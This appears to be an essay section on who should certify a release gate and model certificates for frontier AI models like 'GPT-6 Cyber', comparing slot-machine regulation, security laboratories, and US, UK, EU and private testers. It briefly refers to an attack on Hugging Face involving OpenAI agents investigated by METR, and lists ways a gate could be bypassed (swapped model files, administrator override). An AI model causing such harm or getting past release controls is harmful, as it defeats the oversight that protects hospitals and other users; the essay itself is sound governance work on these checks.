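Nevada requires a slot machine to pay back at least 75% of the money that players bet, and the manufacturer must be able to demonstrate the percentage mathematically. Take a simple machine with three reels of 20 equally likely symbols. It has 20³ = 8,000 possible results. If a player who bet one coin on each result would win 7,200 coins in total, then:

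*payback* = 7,200 / 8,000 = 90%

The machine passes, and the proof covers everything it can do. An evaluator can work this out from the program and the prize table without playing a game.

Nobody can do this for GPT-6 Cyber. Even a 100-token request, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible versions. The weights determine how the model will respond to each, but no known method lets an evaluator tell from the weights whether any of the responses is a working attack on a hospital. The evaluator has to try a sample and judge how far the results apply to the rest. A digest can identify a model as exactly as it identifies a slot machine's program, but Nevada also understands how the program will behave.

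After approval, Nevada requires slot machines that involve skill to compare their actual payback with the theoretical figure every 10,000 games. If the two differ by more than four percentage points three times in a row, the machine must stop. AI developers can monitor a model too, but they have no theoretical figure for how often it should produce something dangerous, so a change in the observed rate might come from the model, the users or the monitor.

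AI updates are also harder to sort into those that need approval and those that don't. Nevada lets gambling machine manufacturers change artistic features, such as graphics and sound, without the approval it requires for changes to the game itself, unless players need those features to understand the game. But retraining a model to sound friendlier changes the same weights that hold its knowledge of computer security, so the authority couldn't safely exempt the update just because its purpose was harmless.

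Aircraft are a closer comparison, since MCAS showed that engineers can also misjudge how a complex system will behave. But after the crashes, investigators traced the fault to a sensor, a software function and a missing cross-check, and Boeing redesigned those parts. When a model misbehaves, its developer can retrain it and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer, but usually can't identify the faulty part or show that the repair will hold in untested situations.

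## Who would certify the release gate?

Nevada regulators can confirm that a slot machine runs the approved program and calculate what that program pays out. For GPT-6 Cyber, identifying the model and evaluating it are separate jobs, so a release gate would need two certificates, one for each.

A model certificate would confirm that a particular model, with particular safeguard settings, passed its tests. A gate certificate would confirm that nobody can release a model through OpenAI's servers without a valid permission. One certificate can be sound even when the other isn't. If the testers missed a danger, a dangerous model will pass through a gate that works perfectly. If an administrator can switch off the gate's check, the servers may be running a different model from the one that was tested.

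The model certifier needs people who can attack networks, design biology tests and read long transcripts of a model's reasoning. The gate certifier needs cryptographers, chip engineers and people who can break into server rooms. It can test the gate with a harmless file instead of the real model's weights. A gate certificate could last for years and cover many releases, while a new version of GPT-6 Cyber might need a new model certificate within weeks.

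### Candidates for the model certificate

| Candidate | Legal mandate | Skill | Access | Independence | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Voluntary testing only | Strong | By agreement | Weak towards the White House | About 30 staff |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Designates "covered" models | Strong on cyberattacks | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Sets the test and applies it | Large, but secretive |
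| UK AI Security Institute | None over developers | Best public record | By agreement | Good towards developers | About three times CAISSI's staff |
| EU AI Office | Can evaluate models | Still growing | Can demand it | Good towards developers | 40 safety staff in June |
| Private verifiers | Depends on the state | Varies | By invitation or contract | Depends on who pays | Small |

CAISSI is the obvious American choice. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns it to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. But it works through voluntary agreements. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so a European regulator would have reason to hesitate before relying on its certificate.

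Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but the centre has few of them and little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer's figure for this year is about $15 million because it includes part of a government loan.

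The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. The White House removed one director in April after four days in the job. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its test reports. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House in a letter to let publication continue where possible, because outside researchers build on the results. The halt apparently didn't cover Chinese models, since the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out a week after the first press reports of the halt. A certifier that published only the failures of foreign models would have trouble persuading anyone that American models had passed.

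According to two former officials quoted by the Associated Press, the White House recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or muted as a result. Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

The events of June give the second view some support, because even an independent expert body isn't much use if decision-makers ignore it. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export-control order, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Advisers with better access to the president decided the matter among themselves.

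But if a gate made the servers require CAISSI's signature, a release without it would fail even if no one at the White House listened to the centre. The centre would then need less influence over officials, though it would need more protection from them.

### The intelligence agencies

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June executive order has the NSA's director both help set the standard for "covered" models and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

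The NSA knows how hostile states break into networks and can use that knowledge in tests that CAISSI couldn't design alone. Gold reports in *'It feels like early COVID'* (CNN, August) that some officials want to route testing through the agency. Others told her that only CAISSI has the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. In October, President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes the vice president and the Treasury Secretary (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). That could strengthen the intelligence agencies' claim to the job.

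The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It attacks foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so a model that finds unknown security holes is valuable to it. Many cryptographers remember that NIST recommended a random-number generator in 2006 and dropped it in 2014, after press reports suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it. Foreign customers would probably not accept a model certificate from the NSA alone.

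It would be better for the agency to run a few classified tests and send the certifier a signed result for each. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a different approach, with federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' fees. Because their money comes from the government, mostly the Defense Department, they would be more independent of developers such as OpenAI than of the government.

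### British and European testers

The UK AI Security Institute has the best public record. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that its American counterpart found.

Like CAISSI, the institute has no regulatory powers, and it depends on American goodwill. On its face, the June export-control order applied to British testers too. If a release required the institute's signature, Washington could block it by denying the testers access. The institute would be more useful as a source of a second opinion, with a rule that a missing opinion delays a release only briefly.

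The EU's AI Office is the only candidate that can demand access. It can also call on outside experts, and the EU appointed 60 in June (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). But its job is to find out whether a developer has broken the AI Act, and it has no procedure for certifying a model before launch.

The EU also has notified bodies, which are mostly private organisations that national governments authorise to check products such as medical devices. Under the AI Act they assess some high-risk systems but not general-purpose models. A body that already certifies patient monitors could also check that the hospital's monitor server rejects unsigned updates.

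### Private verifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) offers the fullest plan for private certification. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own published safety standards. Developers could choose one of these bodies and submit to a yearly audit, or decline to take part.

In exchange for becoming certified, a developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. If criminals used GPT-6 Cyber against a hospital, the hospital could sue a certified OpenAI only if the company had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. OpenAI would still be liable for its own use of its models, so the protection wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

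Ball expects competition to produce cheaper and more inventive oversight, but developers could all choose the most lenient certifier. His answer is to let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, in which case every developer it had certified would immediately lose its protection. OpenAI would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients.

That penalty may be too severe to use. If a release gate depended on the same certificates, revoking one licence could shut down the models of two or three developers and cut off every hospital and bank that relied on them. The certifier would know that the commission was reluctant to do this. A milder penalty, such as barring the certifier from new work while others retested its models, would be a more credible threat.

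An early version of California's SB 813 offered a similar bargain. Under that version, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private certifiers, and a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. An injured person could still have won by proving that the developer had not. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his proposal.

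The legislature removed that presumption. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verifiers, so the first ones may start work later than that. Because the law doesn't require developers to hire a verifier and gives them little legal benefit for doing so, it will probably do more to set standards for verifiers than to create demand for them.

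Illinois took the opposite approach. In July its governor signed a law that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In December, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on the Assure Act, a new Californian proposal to place outside auditors inside the companies. These auditors would see far more than those who visit once a year, but they might also come to think like the companies they audit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one power station for this reason.

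Few organisations are ready to act as certifiers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, promotes audits and develops standards for them but doesn't plan to audit companies itself. It has proposed four levels of assurance, the highest of which is meant to be strong enough for a treaty between states. A scale like this would be useful for a release gate because a token could record how thorough the certifier's checks were.

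Business groups opposed AB 1405, California's companion law on auditors, partly because qualified auditors and agreed standards didn't exist yet, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Legislature. The shortage was real, but auditors won't train for work that nobody orders. Laboratories that test security hardware, for example, grew up largely because government buyers required certificates.

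### Who can certify the lock?

The natural candidates to test the release gate for certification are the laboratories that already test products against FIPS 140-3, the American and Canadian standard for devices and software that protect cryptographic keys. The manufacturer pays one of these accredited private laboratories to test its product, and the two governments then review the report and issue the certificate. At the third of the standard's four levels, a device must erase its unprotected keys if somebody opens its cover.

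Certification is slow. Version 3.1.2 of OpenSSL, a free encryption library that much of the internet uses, came out in August 2023 and received a FIPS 140-3 certificate in March 2025, 19 months later. By then its developers had released three newer series of the software.

Common Criteria, an international scheme, covers a wider range of products, including the EU's tachographs. A laboratory checks a product against a written list of security claims. American evaluations against narrow, standard lists are supposed to take about six months, while deeper ones often take more than a year. About 30 countries, not including China, accept each other's certificates, though generally only for the less demanding evaluations.

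Neither a FIPS certificate nor a Common Criteria certificate would be enough. A FIPS certificate covers the device that holds the authority's key, but not the room it stands in or the people who can ask it to sign. DigiNotar also kept its keys in a secure device, and intruders still used them to issue fraudulent certificates. No published list of Common Criteria claims describes a release gate, so somebody would have to write that list first.

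The gate certifier would also need to attack the finished installation. It could present expired and revoked tokens, swap the model file, cut the network connection, log in as the most powerful administrator, and try to reach the same model through a cloud partner. The gate should refuse in each case. A second laboratory could repeat the tests, so the authority could catch a careless or dishonest laboratory fairly easily. It is therefore much safer to let competing private laboratories certify the gate than to let them certify the model, because two honest certifiers may disagree about the model.

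Chip makers already act as roots of trust, though no public body chose them for this role. They shouldn't also certify the gate, since AI developers are among their largest customers and Nvidia has invested in OpenAI. Instead, they should supply the attestation and let an outside laboratory examine how they make and store the signing keys.

### Five developers

A private market for model certificates makes most sense when there are too many products for the government to test. Khan points out that the United States has only about five frontier developers. She thinks a government assessor could start sooner than a new private profession, would avoid the conflict of interest in being paid by the company it assesses, and could work closer to classified evidence. She accepts that a mixed system might become reasonable as the number of model versions grows.

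The small number of developers also makes private certifiers less independent. If three certifiers divided five clients among them, each would have one or two, and losing a client would cost it at least half its income. An accounting firm with 200 similar clients would lose only 0.5 per cent of its income if one left.

The government would need more staff than it has. Suppose each developer releases six versions a year that need a full evaluation, and each evaluation takes six people six weeks:

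5 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,080 *person-weeks*

That is about 24 people working 45 weeks a year, or most of CAISSI's staff, who also study Chinese models and write guidelines.

Computing costs are harder to predict. Khan expects them to be modest compared with the pay of scarce experts and the cost of classified computers, and the British institute's twelve runs on Zero Energy support that view. But Stan reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits. If all 30 evaluations needed that much, the total would be $12 million, more than CAISSI's regular allocation. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would authorise $100 million a year, which would be ample. A separate House bill offered only $20 million when Transformer reported on it in July.

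A government assessor is the better choice for the model certificate, provided Congress funds it. The main drawback is that one employer would control everyone who could object to a release. Private verifiers could reduce that danger by repeating a sample of the tests.

### Who accredits, who pays and who is liable?

NIST already accredits the laboratories that test cryptographic products, so it could accredit gate laboratories without a new institution. For model verification, Obernolte and Trahan propose that the testing centre, CAISSI, license private auditors. They would move CAISSI out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. If CAISSI also issued model certificates, it would be licensing the people who check its work, so a separate office should do the licensing.

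SB 813 lists reasonable grounds for removing a verifier, including false statements in an application, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it, according to CalMatters. The ban doesn't apply after the audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, notes that one of its contributors has moved to Anthropic and that Ball, who advised on it, has moved to OpenAI. There's nothing improper in these moves, but a certifier's staff would know that the companies they were testing might later employ them. A waiting period of a year or two seems sensible, although it would make recruiting harder.

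SB 813 lets a verifier charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a verifier that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Khan mentions rotation and independent selection as standard remedies. With a common industry fund like the one Anthropic proposes, the authority could choose the certifier itself. At $1 million per evaluation, 30 evaluations a year would cost the five developers an average of $6 million each.

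A developer can also pay a certifier in kind. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplied the $400,000 of credits, and METR's team used a model from the same family as the agents it was investigating. These ties don't show that the findings were wrong, but a certifier should have its own computing budget and be able to check its results with another company's model.

If a certificate is wrong, the developer should normally remain liable, because it built the model and profits from it. Suing the certifier can be difficult. In 2010 French inspectors found that the manufacturer PIP had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that national law decides whether such a body is liable to patients, and French courts disagreed about TÜV's liability for years.

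Suing a US government certifier would be harder still, because federal law protects officials' use of discretion. That protection does not cover officials who skip a step the law requires. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court let a family pursue a claim over a polio vaccine, partly because they alleged that officials had licensed it without legally required test data. A victim could therefore have a case if CAISI approved a release without a compulsory test, but probably not if it ran every test and misjudged the results.

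The same distinction would work for private certifiers. If they had to pay for every harm caused by a model they certified, a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack would cost them $10 million a year in expected losses, more than many small certifiers could earn. They should be liable for tests they skipped or misreported, and carry insurance to cover that liability.

### When does an update need a new certificate?

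A certificate for an exact version stops applying when the version changes. When somebody finds a security hole in certified encryption software, users have to choose between the certified version, which has the hole, and a repaired version that may not be certified yet. For urgent repairs to a release gate, the authority could give quick oral approval, as Nevada does, and have the laboratory check the repair afterwards.

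AI models may change even more often. Ball observes that developers deliver small updates almost weekly, and concludes that oversight should focus on the company instead of the model. A yearly audit of OpenAI would reveal habits that no single test could. But a server would have to check the digest of the model itself, so the gate would still need a certificate for each model.

OpenAI's blueprint asks for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation, but doesn't propose any. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes a useful method from American medical-device law, the "predetermined change control plan", for devices that change after they go on sale. The manufacturer states in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the regulator accepts the plan, changes within it don't need a new application.

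OpenAI could similarly agree on a plan for GPT-6 Cyber. After each small update, it would repeat a fixed set of tests on the certifier's computers. The certifier's software would sign an extension if the model's attack scores were no more than two points above the original certified scores and the safeguards blocked at least as many forbidden requests. If each update were compared only with the previous one, ten updates that each added two points would add 20 without any review. New tools, new kinds of customers or a larger change in scores would require a full evaluation.

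Medical regulators had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices by early 2025, but none used generative AI, so nobody had tried such a plan on a model that writes text or code.

### A workable division of roles

| Job | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Test the model and sign the model certificate | CAISSI, with classified results from the NSA |
| Repeat a sample of the tests | The UK institute or a licensed private verifier |
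| Test the gate and sign the gate certificate | Accredited security laboratories that the authority selects |
| Accredit the gate laboratories | NIST |
| License private model verifiers | A separate public office |
| Supply attestation | Chip makers, under outside inspection |
| Sign the release | An official whom Congress names, outside CAISSI |
| Pay | Developers through a common fee, and Congress |

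This arrangement uses existing institutions for most of the gate certificate. Its weakest part is CAISSI's signature on the model certificate. With a small staff, the centre would have to judge evidence that experts interpret differently, while the White House could dismiss its director and stop its reports.

A stronger lock can't make up for this. Suppose 10% of model certificates are wrong and somebody gets past the gate in 1% of releases. If the two failures are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is:

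1 − 0.90 × 0.99 = 10.9%

Making the gate ten times harder to bypass would reduce this only to about 10.1%. Halving the errors in the model certificates would reduce it to about 6%.

Congress could protect the centre by giving its director a fixed term, funding it for several years at a time, and requiring it to publish each verdict with the reasons it can safely disclose. The second tester's verdict should be public too. If CAISSI approved GPT-6 Cyber and the British institute advised against it, the official could still sign the release, but would have to explain why. The two institutes should also use different tests.
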